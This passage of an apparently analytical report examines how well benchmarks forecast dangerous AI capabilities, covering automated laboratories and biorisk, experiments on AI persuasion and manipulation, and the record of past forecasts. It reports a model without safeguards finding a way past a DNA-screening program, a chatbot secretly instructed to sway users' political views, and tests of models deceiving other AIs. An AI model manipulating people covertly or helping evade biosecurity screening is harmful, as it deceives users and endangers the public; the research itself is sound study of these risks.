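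Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which similarly found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

### Robots that follow written instructions

A model doesn't need a human helper if it can control the equipment. The easiest case is a liquid-handling robot, which moves measured amounts of liquid between containers according to a program, so the model's task is to write code. In one of SecureBio's tests, agents write a program that makes such a robot join pieces of DNA, and they can try it out on a simulator. The pre-release version of GPT-5.5 did better than the median human expert, although it sometimes made simple mistakes such as indenting its code wrongly.

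Coding scores should predict this skill fairly well, since most of the task is writing the program. But a simulator mainly checks whether the machine could carry out the commands. It may not reveal a blocked tube or a spoiled sample, and someone still has to load the robot and fix it when it jams. A forecaster who treated success in the simulator as success in the laboratory would again predict the capability too early, by however long it takes to make the physical work reliable.

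Companies are now building laboratories that automate more of the experimental work. Riddle (2026), in *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments*, visited one at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, where robots have replaced the laboratory benches. The goal is for robots to take over researchers' most laborious work. Reshma Shetty, a co-founder, called the first notebook entry written by a model a "really wild moment". Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, reports on other automated laboratories that run around the clock, on subjects from battery chemistry to cancer therapies, though people still have to step in, as the headline suggests.

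A forecaster would most want to count those interventions. If a laboratory published how many experiments its robots completed between human repairs, several years of figures would show how fast reliability was improving, much as the time between failures does for self-driving cars. The total number of experiments is much less informative, because a laboratory can increase it just by adding machines.

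Success in an automated laboratory is also weak evidence of how robots will perform elsewhere. Engineers design these laboratories so that every container is in a known position. An ordinary laboratory has cluttered benches, unlabelled bottles and lids that stick. A robot working there has to recognise objects it hasn't seen before and adjust its grip when one slips. Exam scores don't measure these abilities, and even a well-written control program doesn't demonstrate them.

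Forecasters can't yet put robot manipulation on the same graph as text tests. METR's comparison of domains had no data on manipulation, and its only physical series, self-driving, improved several times more slowly than mathematics and coding. A robot's score also depends on its gripper, its cameras, the objects and the room, so another laboratory can't reproduce a robot test as exactly as a text test. Without a shared test that stays the same for years, a forecaster could mistake better hardware or an easier room for a more capable model.

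One reason to expect the gap to persist is that text models learned from a vast supply of existing writing, while records of robots handling objects are scarce, and collecting more takes time and physical machines. Simulations are faster but leave out some of the friction, spills and breakages that make the work hard. On the other hand, a language model can already do the planning, and once one robot learns a movement, its owner can copy the software to every identical machine. Progress could therefore speed up sharply after a slow start, in which case a forecast that extended the early trend in a straight line would predict too late a date.

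### Paying someone else to do the work

A person with no laboratory skill may not need a coach or a household robot, because cloud laboratories carry out experiments for remote customers. AI Frontiers warns that these laboratories widen access to dangerous capabilities, and that AI agents could eventually perform steps for a malicious user instead of giving instructions. If ordering an experiment mostly requires writing a clear request, text skill is much closer to what a user needs.

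For a forecast, this changes how the requirements combine. A project can't succeed until every requirement is available, but physical skill can come from whichever source is ready first:

date of danger = later of (knowledge, earlier of (skilled user, hired laboratory))

Suppose, for illustration, that in 2026 models can supply the knowledge, in 2028 an outside laboratory would do the work for anyone who asked, and in 2032 models could coach beginners through it. The danger would arrive in 2028. A forecast based only on text scores would be two years too early, and one based only on trials with beginners would be four years too late. If laboratories checked their customers well enough to refuse the order, the danger would arrive in 2032 instead.

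Access therefore depends partly on rules and business practice, which don't follow trends in model scores. AI Frontiers recommends that cloud laboratories screen requests for known hazardous genetic sequences, as companies that sell made-to-order DNA often do. But in SecureBio's tests, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards reliably identified a known way past one commercial screening program, though SecureBio judged the method inconvenient in practice. The version with safeguards refused the task.

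Hired services also have limits. An automated laboratory can do only what its machines allow, it keeps records of each order, and its staff may ask questions. Few laboratories would knowingly take on dangerous work, and splitting a project among several suppliers would return some of the planning and assembly to the customer. These obstacles hardly matter for legitimate research, because nobody needs to hide its purpose. AI could therefore speed up ordinary biology through automated laboratories well before it made an attack much easier.

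## Experiments on whether AI can persuade people

The same words can win over one reader and annoy another, so a text benchmark can't use an answer key to measure whether an argument is persuasive. This problem remains even though a chatbot persuades by writing, which might make text benchmarks seem a better guide to persuasion than to laboratory work.

### How researchers measure persuasion

In a typical experiment, participants rate their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign some of them to talk to a chatbot that argues for the statement. The rest form a control group, which might chat about something unrelated. Everyone then rates the statement again:

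effect = average final rating with persuasion − average final rating in the control group

If the averages are 58 and 50, the effect is 8 percentage points. Many people may have moved slightly or a few may have moved a lot, so this doesn't mean that 8% of people changed sides. The control group shows how much ratings would have changed anyway, and the initial ratings make the estimate more precise.

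Comparing models this way takes many participants. Suppose final ratings typically vary by 15 points between people who started with the same opinion. Reliably detecting a one-point difference between two models would then take about 3,500 people per model. Few models get such a test, so forecasters have no long, regular series of scores to extrapolate from.

Researchers often use stand-ins for people, such as an AI judge that rates arguments or a model that plays the person being persuaded. Stand-ins are easy to rerun on each new model and allow manipulation tests that would be unethical on people, but they may not respond as people do. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) found that human persuaders could win over a perfectly rational program, while OpenAI's o3 could not. When the targets were people acting on their own preferences, o3 succeeded 66% of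 the time and human persuaders 45%. A forecaster who relied on the program would have wrongly concluded that o3 was still less persuasive than people, and so would have predicted too late a date for AI to match them.

### Single messages

In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) tested whether larger models write more persuasive messages. They had 24 models write 720 messages on ten US policy issues. The 25,982 adults in the experiment read a message by a model, one by a human researcher or no message, then gave their opinion on an issue. A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points.

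Doubling a model's number of parameters, the values it learns in training, made it about 0.9 points more persuasive, whether the number rose from 7 billion to 14 billion or from 150 billion to 300 billion. In direct comparisons, the leading models of the time, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters. No model was significantly more persuasive than the human researchers.

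Diminishing returns to size don't necessarily mean slow progress over time. If developers doubled model size every year, this curve would predict the same gain every year. The explanation Hackenburg and colleagues found for the larger models' advantage is a better reason to expect a plateau.

The researchers scored each message on basic task completion, meaning whether it was coherent, stayed on the issue and argued for the assigned side. Small models often failed at this. After they adjusted for task completion, the link between model size and persuasiveness shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant. The leading models already had perfect scores, so they could not improve on this measure.

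If that explanation is right, general ability helps a model persuade until it can reliably write a sensible argument, and helps little after that. Extending the early trend would then overestimate how persuasive later models will be. But a forecaster who expected human-level persuasion to arrive with expert-level exam scores would have predicted it too late, since models already matched the human messages in spring 2024.

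The adjustment is weaker evidence than the main experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues hadn't planned it in advance, and model size and task completion rose together, so their effects are hard to separate with only 24 models. A message of about 200 words also leaves a more capable model little room to be more persuasive.

### Conversations, training and prompts

In a conversation, a model can answer people's objections. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. GPT-4o moved opinion by about 9 points in conversation, compared with 6.1 points when people only read a message it had written.

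The experiments also separately tested several ways of making a model more persuasive, and the table shows the gain from each. The starting effects come mostly from the version Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science*.

| Change | Starting effect (points) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much training compute | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 8.6 | 3.5 |
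| Persuasion training, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Persuasion training, developers' own models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Tailoring to the individual | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The persuasion training in the table used a second model, called a reward model, which learned from 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. This made a small model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. Training a model only to imitate successful conversations had no significant effect.

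Tailoring messages to individual readers increased persuasion less than many people fear, although the evidence is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites an experiment by Matz and colleagues in which messages tailored to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive.

These results suggest that persuasiveness could jump without a matching jump in model size. The newer version of GPT-4o came out less than eight months after the older one and was 3.5 points more persuasive. A forecast based on compute would have missed this gain. At 1.6 points per tenfold increase in training compute, getting it from compute alone would take about 160 times as much, or more than three and a half years if training compute quadrupled every year. Grok-3 probably used about 12 times as much training compute as GPT-4o, so the forecast would also have predicted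 that it would be more persuasive than the newer version, but it was less persuasive.

However, compute isn't the same as general ability. The additional training that made GPT-4o more persuasive may also have raised its scores on text tests. If so, a forecaster using a capability index might have predicted part of the increase in persuasiveness. The experiments are good evidence that size alone is a poor predictor of persuasiveness, but weaker evidence that text scores are also poor predictors.

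### Newer models

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) defend the link between general ability and persuasiveness. They tested seven models on 19,145 people in two experiments in 2025. In the first, conversations with AI raised the share of participants who supported an immigration policy by 20 percentage points, while a campaign video raised it by 14. An earlier experiment with an older model had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion, so the researchers conclude that recent gains in general ability have made models substantially more persuasive.

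Their ranking of models does not fit that conclusion well. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok 4 was the least, even though Chen and colleagues cite Grok 4's score of 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, about twice o3's, as a sign of how fast general ability was rising. Newer models may well be more persuasive, but developers also changed their training methods over the same period, so general ability may not be the reason.

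The effect of prompting also varies. Telling models to use facts and evidence didn't make them more persuasive overall in the first of these experiments, and it cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17 points to 13. A forecaster therefore can't assume a prompt that works on one model will work on its successors.

By 2026, models were more persuasive than human experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 against opponents who included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to research them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The models still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. They also beat professional charity canvassers by 5.9 points.

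The models' advantage seems to come mainly from how much they write. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the models to roughly human length and speed, the models only tied with debaters who had practised against them. These limits also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted the persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims. Exams that reward a single correct answer don't measure how many relevant claims a model can produce in ten minutes.

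The average AI effect rose from 10.6 points in the 2025 conversation experiments, where models had similar instructions, to 13.9 points in the first two of these newer experiments. Some of the increase may reflect better models, but the newer conversations were also longer, and the debaters had picked issues on which they expected to be persuasive. Even if better models explain the whole increase, persuasion is improving gradually. It also has a limit that time horizons don't, because someone who already rates a statement at 80 can move up by only 20 points.

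General ability could matter more for persuasion when a model adapts to someone over a long relationship. Remembering what the person said last month, working out why an argument failed and planning a different approach are skills that only stronger models have. The 2025 experiments offer some support for this, since larger models were more persuasive in conversation even when all had the same later training. But most of the conversations lasted less than 15 minutes, so the experiments can't show whether greater ability makes models more persuasive over months. If it does, forecasts that assume persuasiveness will level off as models improve will predict dangerous levels of persuasion too late.

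### Whether automated tests agree

*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) ran nine published automated tests of persuasion on the same 15 models. It also measured each model's general ability by averaging the model's scores on MMLU-Pro and an instruction-following test. One persuasion test, in which a model argues for a wrong answer in a debate, gave results too unreliable to use in most of the analysis. The table shows how closely the models' ranking on each of the other eight tests matched their ranking by general ability, where 1 is a perfect match and −1 is a complete reversal.

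| Task | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|
| Raise another AI's support for an opinion | 0.90 |
| Justify choosing one argument over another | 0.65 |
| Persuade a simulated person to eat less meat | 0.63 |
| Rewrite a text to make it more persuasive | 0.58 |
| Get another AI to say a secret word without noticing | 0.58 |
| Talk a reluctant AI into a harmless request | 0.50 |
| Trick another AI into giving money | −0.04 |
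| Convince another AI of a false claim | −0.57 |

Results on the eight persuasion tests were only weakly correlated. The average correlation between two tests was 0.25, compared with a median of 0.73 between the ordinary benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection. The smallest models ranked near the bottom on most tests, but among the five most advanced models, which matter most for forecasts of danger, the average correlation was zero. Five models are too few to estimate it precisely, but a forecaster who switched tests could easily find a different model in the lead and a different trend.

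Refusals explain part of the disagreement. Claude Fable 5.1 was near the top on most tests of honest argument but refused every game that involved the secret word. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the false claim instead of defending it in 64% of attempts. When it argued as instructed, it convinced the other AI 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across models. It may have defended only the more believable claims, which would inflate the 91%.

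A low score on manipulation can therefore mean that a model refuses to manipulate people even though it is able to. Someone who removed the model's safeguards, or trained an open model to comply, could then use that ability. Forecasts based on the scores of released models would therefore predict dangerous manipulation later than it actually arrives.

All the tests that needed a simulated person used GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly weak model, so none of these results shows which model would persuade people best. A strong correlation with general ability may even be a defect, because a test in which another AI is persuaded by whatever a capable model writes could just be measuring general ability again.

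### Whether people act, and for how long

Persuasion matters more if it changes what people do as well as what they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that asked a total of 14,779 people in the UK to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

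The models and prompts that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signatures was 0.05. With so few combinations, the true correlation could plausibly be between about −0.5 and 0.5, so this doesn't establish that the two effects are unrelated. But the prompt to use facts about the issue was among the best for changing opinions and the worst of eight for getting signatures. Conversations changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, and produced signatures mainly among those who did. A forecaster who tracked only opinions could therefore misjudge a model's ability to mobilise supporters.

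AI also raised more money than professional canvassers. In the 2026 experiments comparing AI with experts, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by 21 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for the charity increased it by 7 pence. Participants gave away real money, but at most £1, so the results don't show that AI could persuade someone to give away their savings or commit a crime.

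The effects faded. In the 2025 conversation experiments, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect on opinion remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the expert experiments five to ten months later, the AI effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new donation after four and a half months. By contrast, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an effect on moral judgements that was no weaker after two weeks, but the study had only about 50 participants.

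Persuasion that wears off quickly can still do harm. A fraudster needs a victim to believe a story only until the money is sent, and a campaign can time its messages for the last days before a vote. But unless repeated conversations can sustain the effect, AI is further from producing lasting changes in political views than the immediate effects suggest.

### Persuasion in ordinary use

In most of these experiments, researchers chose a topic and paid participants to discuss it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant with web search and voice features, and 3,160 people used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group used a version secretly instructed to argue against each participant's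 view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary assistant throughout. A third used the ordinary assistant and then had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. When the researchers treated one of the survey questions as a hypothetical vote, covert persuasion had an effect of about 1 percentage point, which is not distinguishable from zero, and the open conversation had an effect of about 21 points.

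The number of people who encountered the intended argument explains only part of the tenfold difference. The secret instructions raised the share who encountered it by about 50 percentage points, so the estimated effect on those people was twice the overall effect, at 0.068, but still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing mention in a chat about something else was much less persuasive than a sustained argument, and people whose conversations offered more chances to raise the argument were no more persuaded.

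A company could instruct its chatbot to raise politics more often, but users might notice. Even these restrained instructions made participants slightly more likely to think the assistant was biased and less willing to keep using it. But Velez and colleagues changed only the assistant's instructions and didn't train it to persuade. They also studied only one issue, chosen because opinions on it should be easy to change. The experiment is strong evidence against large effects from this kind of covert persuasion, but not against large effects from AI that contacts people directly and argues openly.

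A forecaster who correctly predicted when models would win arguments in paid experiments would expect mass influence through everyday chatbots too soon. When AI contacts people directly, the missing skills may be finding targets, running accounts and keeping people talking. These tasks are more like carrying out a long plan than writing a good argument, so agent tests may be a better guide to them than persuasion tests.

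### A risk without a fixed threshold

In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* and chose to handle it through usage rules instead. It no longer issued the rating that one question in a 2025 forecasting survey depended on, so that question went unresolved.

Some safety policies still cover persuasion. The EU's code of practice lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers must assess, and Google DeepMind has added it to its framework. But the evidence offers little help in choosing a threshold. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rated the evidence that persuasion could contribute to a loss of control as "weakly plausible", since it came from few studies or narrow settings. The review covered models only up to mid-2025.

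Models have now out-persuaded human experts in text conversations, which might have seemed a natural threshold for danger. But most of the effect on opinion disappeared within months, and covert persuasion in everyday use barely worked. To predict when AI persuasion would become dangerous, a forecaster would have to specify how many people a model must reach, what it must get them to do and how long the effect must last.

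## How past forecasts turned out

Forecasters have made dated predictions about AI for long enough to show which way they tend to err. Most of the predictions with known results are about benchmark scores. Predictions about dangerous skills and AI's effects on the world are much rarer, and have erred in both directions.

In 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt set up a contest to predict AI benchmark scores a year ahead. The forecasters expected the best model to reach about 13% on MATH, a collection of competition problems for school students, and 57% on MMLU. The actual scores in mid-2022 were about 50% and 68%.

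A larger forecasting tournament in 2022 had similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the predictions of its 169 participants, some of them subject experts and the rest superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. Superforecasters gave a probability of only 9.3% to the result that models achieved on MATH, 7.2% to the result on MMLU, and 2.3% to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which it did. Experts did better, with 21.4%, 25% and 8.6% respectively, but they also expected slower progress than occurred.

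The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but they captured only 0.01 million. Text scores rose sooner than the forecasters expected, while equipment that had to be built arrived later, so they didn't underestimate technology in general. This is only weak evidence about robots and laboratories, because carbon capture also depends on prices and subsidies.

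Individual forecasters in the tournament did no better than a simple program that extended existing trends. The program had an advantage because many of the 38 resolved questions concerned quantities that change slowly. Still, the result gives some support to extending trends in scores.

### A survey of forecasts for 2025

The AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, asked 421 people to predict how AI would develop during 2025. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

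| Benchmark | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% with o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competition problems) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% with o3) | 88% | 80.9% |

On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the code the model is given to start with, and 1 matches human experts. The second figures for FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified include OpenAI's o3 model. The survey's organisers added newer reference scores several weeks after it opened, so some respondents used the older ones.

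These errors are easier to judge as differences in time. If progress on Cybench was steady on a logistic scale, models passed the forecast score of 62% around the middle of the year, about six months early. On OSWorld, they passed the forecast 60% about three months early. On SWE-bench Verified, they passed the forecast 88% late, but by less than six months, since Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5% in June 2026.

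Errors of this size are small compared with the time it takes to build safeguards, but the forecasts covered only one year. Models improved on Cybench nearly twice as fast as the median forecaster expected. The same mistake in a five-year forecast would make the predicted date almost two and a half years too late.

The forecasters' written reasons help explain the Cybench error. Some expected the test to be hard and didn't extend the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny. This second group misjudged what companies would report, so their error is weak evidence about how well people can predict hacking ability.

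Some of the accurate forecasts are also less reassuring than they seem, because the scores they matched may understate what models could do. The RE-Bench result comes from running Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks, and a stronger model might have scored higher. FrontierMath still had its faulty problems at the end of 2025, which held scores down. The forecasters predicted the published score almost exactly, but anyone who concluded that models could solve only 40% of such problems underestimated the models.

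The OSWorld result depends on which system counts. Epoch AI first recorded 66.3% and later changed it to 72.6%, which matches the score of the system that chose among ten attempts. The median forecast was only six points below the first figure.

These forecasters weren't typical of AI experts. Most heard about the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Respondents who expected such machines by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the others, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Epoch AI adds that forecasters can agree about future scores and still disagree by decades about when AI will match people, because they interpret the scores differently.

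The survey also covered AI revenue and public concern. The forecasters were unusually bullish about AI, but they still underestimated revenue. The median forecaster expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey's starting figure was out of date, which explains part of the error but not most of it. The forecasters overestimated public concern, which hardly changed. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

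### Forecasts of company risk levels

The AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels in its 2023 *Preparedness Framework* by the end of 2025:

| Risk | Change | Median probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Happened |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Happened |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Happened |
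| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | No result, because OpenAI dropped the category |

The forecasters gave the lowest probability to the most serious of these changes. That it happened doesn't show the forecast was wrong, since events with a 30% chance happen fairly often. But the three probabilities together imply that one or two of the changes would happen, and all three did, which suggests the forecasts were somewhat too low. This evidence is weak because a single unexpectedly strong model could raise all three levels at once.

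The questions also measured OpenAI's decisions, which aren't quite the same as its models' abilities. To reach the high level for biological risk, a model had to help experts develop new threats or give people with basic training "meaningfully improved assistance" in creating a known one. Epoch AI concludes that forecasters underestimated how much models would help non-experts. Yet when Active Site tested beginners in a laboratory that summer, those with AI were no more likely to complete the core tasks than those without it.

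The two results don't strictly contradict each other. GPT-5.2, which Epoch AI thinks met the standard, came out after the trial, and the standard concerns people with some training. But a company can raise a risk level because it can no longer rule out a danger, as Anthropic's difficulties with biology tests show. A forecaster could therefore be right about what a model can do for a beginner and still be marked wrong because the company was cautious. OpenAI also replaced its framework in April 2025, so deciding whether a model had moved up a level on the old scale took some judgement.

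### Two forecasts about AI and biology

The clearest comparison between forecasts of scores and forecasts of practical skill comes from two studies of biological risk. In the first, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on SecureBio's written test of laboratory troubleshooting. The median respondent expected this only after 2030. In April 2025, more than five years earlier than that forecast, the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 already matched the top team.

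In the second study, Parry and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of Active Site's laboratory trial. The table shows what share of beginners they expected to complete all three core tasks within the eight weeks. The median biosecurity expert's predictions fell between those of the other two groups.

| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
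| Median of all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

These percentages are forecast completion rates, so they reflect beliefs about both how hard the work is for a beginner and how much AI helps. Respondents were wrong about both, but mostly about AI. At 12%, about nine people in the internet group would have finished. Five did, and chance could easily explain the difference. At 27%, about 21 people in the AI group would have finished, but only four did. That result suggests the true completion rate was probably no higher than about 13%, so the forecast was clearly too high.

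Respondents in both studies mostly misjudged how good existing models were at a particular task, rather than how fast models would improve. SecureBio didn't publish its test until April 2025, so respondents in the first study probably had no series of past scores to extrapolate from. Models reached the threshold within months of the survey, so they must have been close to it when respondents were predicting a wait of more than five years. In the second study, respondents were predicting the outcome of a trial that was already under way and used models they could have tried themselves.

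### Why the errors run in opposite directions

A forecaster who uses a text test to date a danger makes two predictions: when a model will reach a certain score, and how long after that people will be able to do something dangerous with it. An error in either one changes the final date:

error in the danger date = error in the score date + error in the assumed delay

Forecasters in the first study predicted that AI would reach the benchmark score much later than it did. The second study suggests that forecasters also make an error in the opposite direction, by assuming too short a delay between good written answers and practical help.

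The two errors can cancel out. Suppose someone expected a model to match the virologists' score at the start of 2031 and to be a serious help to beginners straight away. A model actually reached that score in April 2025. If serious help comes two years after the score, it arrives in April 2027 and the forecast is almost four years too late. If the delay is eight years, help arrives in 2033 and the forecast is more than two years too early. If the delay is about five and three-quarter years, the errors offset each other and the forecast is exactly right. Nobody knows the delay, because the only large trial so far found no clear benefit.

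The experts' risk estimates suggest that they gave the written test too much weight. In the first study, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched the top team on the written test, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus. The experts therefore treated the test score as at least as alarming as the ability to help non-experts make a virus, which would be far more dangerous.

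The second group reacted less strongly to a hypothetical laboratory result. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a trial in which 25% of beginners succeeded with AI and 5% succeeded without it, their median risk estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. The two groups contained different people and answered different questions, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, it is hard to see why a high score on a written test should increase the risk more than a fivefold increase in laboratory success.

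One pair of studies can show that the two kinds of error exist, but not how common each is. Both studies concern virology, where the practical work is unusually hard to learn from text. The laboratory forecast can be compared with only one result, and only nine people finished the trial. Zhang and colleagues found a fourfold benefit for beginners working on biology problems at a computer, so a forecast of large gains there would have been right.

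Superforecasters came closest on the laboratory trial, but in the 2022 tournament they underestimated benchmark progress more than the experts did. Their better laboratory forecast may come less from insight into laboratory work than from a habit of predicting that AI will change little. That habit would produce an accurate forecast for a trial that found no benefit, but a poor one for a test where scores rose sharply. The differences between groups in Parry and colleagues' survey were also not statistically significant.

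After learning the result, respondents cautiously predicted that 7% of the AI group would finish if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030 (median estimates). In a trial of the same size, that would be about five people and eight or nine people, respectively. These predictions could prove too low, since Rodriguez and colleagues found that a 2026 model got right some of the cloning advice that a 2025 model had got wrong. The respondents' median estimate of epidemic risk fell only slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%.

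### Predictions of scores and mathematics

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders, policy researchers and superforecasters. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had predicted.

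A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. Earlier leading models had solved one problem each, and three different problems in total. GPT-5.2's result was a real improvement, but with so few problems, a model with a long-run success rate of 14% could occasionally solve five by luck. Todd gives a higher score of 53% for the end of 2025, possibly from a different set of problems, but the forecast was much too low by either figure.

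Mathematics produced the largest errors. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve a major unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters still put the chance of a solution that year at only 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI agents, to the Navier–Stokes problem.

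Todd had given a 7% chance of this by the end of 2027, partly because solving problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, seemed likely to be much easier than finding something new. The gap turned out to be small, so a text test was a better guide to original work in mathematics than even a fairly optimistic forecaster had expected. This fits the view that test scores are most predictive where a computer can check the result.

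Forecasters also underestimated how good AI would become at forecasting. ForecastBench tests how well AI systems predict real events. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* discusses a February 2026 LEAP survey in which the median superforecaster expected AI to overtake superforecasters by 2028. Alexander writes that by November, the best AI forecasters equalled or beat top humans on traditional questions. An exception is AI progress, which AI forecasters underestimate just as people do.

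### Todd's and Cotra's reviews

In October 2026, Todd reviewed the previous 18 months and found that almost everybody had underestimated how fast AI would progress. Most LEAP forecasters expected the 80% time horizon on METR's tasks to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it reached that level in April. They expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual share was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they had reached $100 billion by July. The main exception was company leaders, who Todd reckons were predicting in six months what actually took six to 18.

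Todd identifies two mistakes behind the low forecasts. First, progress sped up in 2024 and continued at the faster pace, but in many forecasts Todd assumed a pace about halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, Todd thought in percentage points when scores were low. A model that goes from 2% to 4% on a hard test has doubled its success rate, and a similar improvement from 10% would take it to 20%, not 12%. Extending the early gains in a straight line therefore gives dates that are too late.

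Reviewing forecasts before their deadlines exaggerates how often they are too slow. A forecast that models will reach a score in 2030 is shown to be too slow as soon as they reach it earlier, but it can't be shown to be too fast until 2030 has passed. In October 2026, many slow forecasts have therefore already been identified, while many that are too fast remain unresolved. For example, Todd's prediction of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. This bias can't explain errors in forecasts whose deadlines had already passed, such as those for 2025, but those errors were mostly smaller. The errors also aren't independent, since a single change in the speed of progress could have caused most of them.

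Cotra revised a forecast even sooner. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. With ten months left, even the old doubling time of seven months implied more than 30 hours by December, which was above Cotra's median. In March, Cotra called the January numbers much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would end the year above 100 hours.

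The revision may have gone too far. In METR's November tests, the leading public models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means a horizon of roughly 40 hours, the result is at the upper end of Cotra's January range and well short of 100 hours. At the latest doubling time of 3.6 months, going from 40 hours to 100 would take nearly five months. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so this isn't a clean test of either forecast. It does show how reacting to one surprising model can move a forecaster from a date that is too late to one that is too early.

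### The record of the AI 2027 scenario

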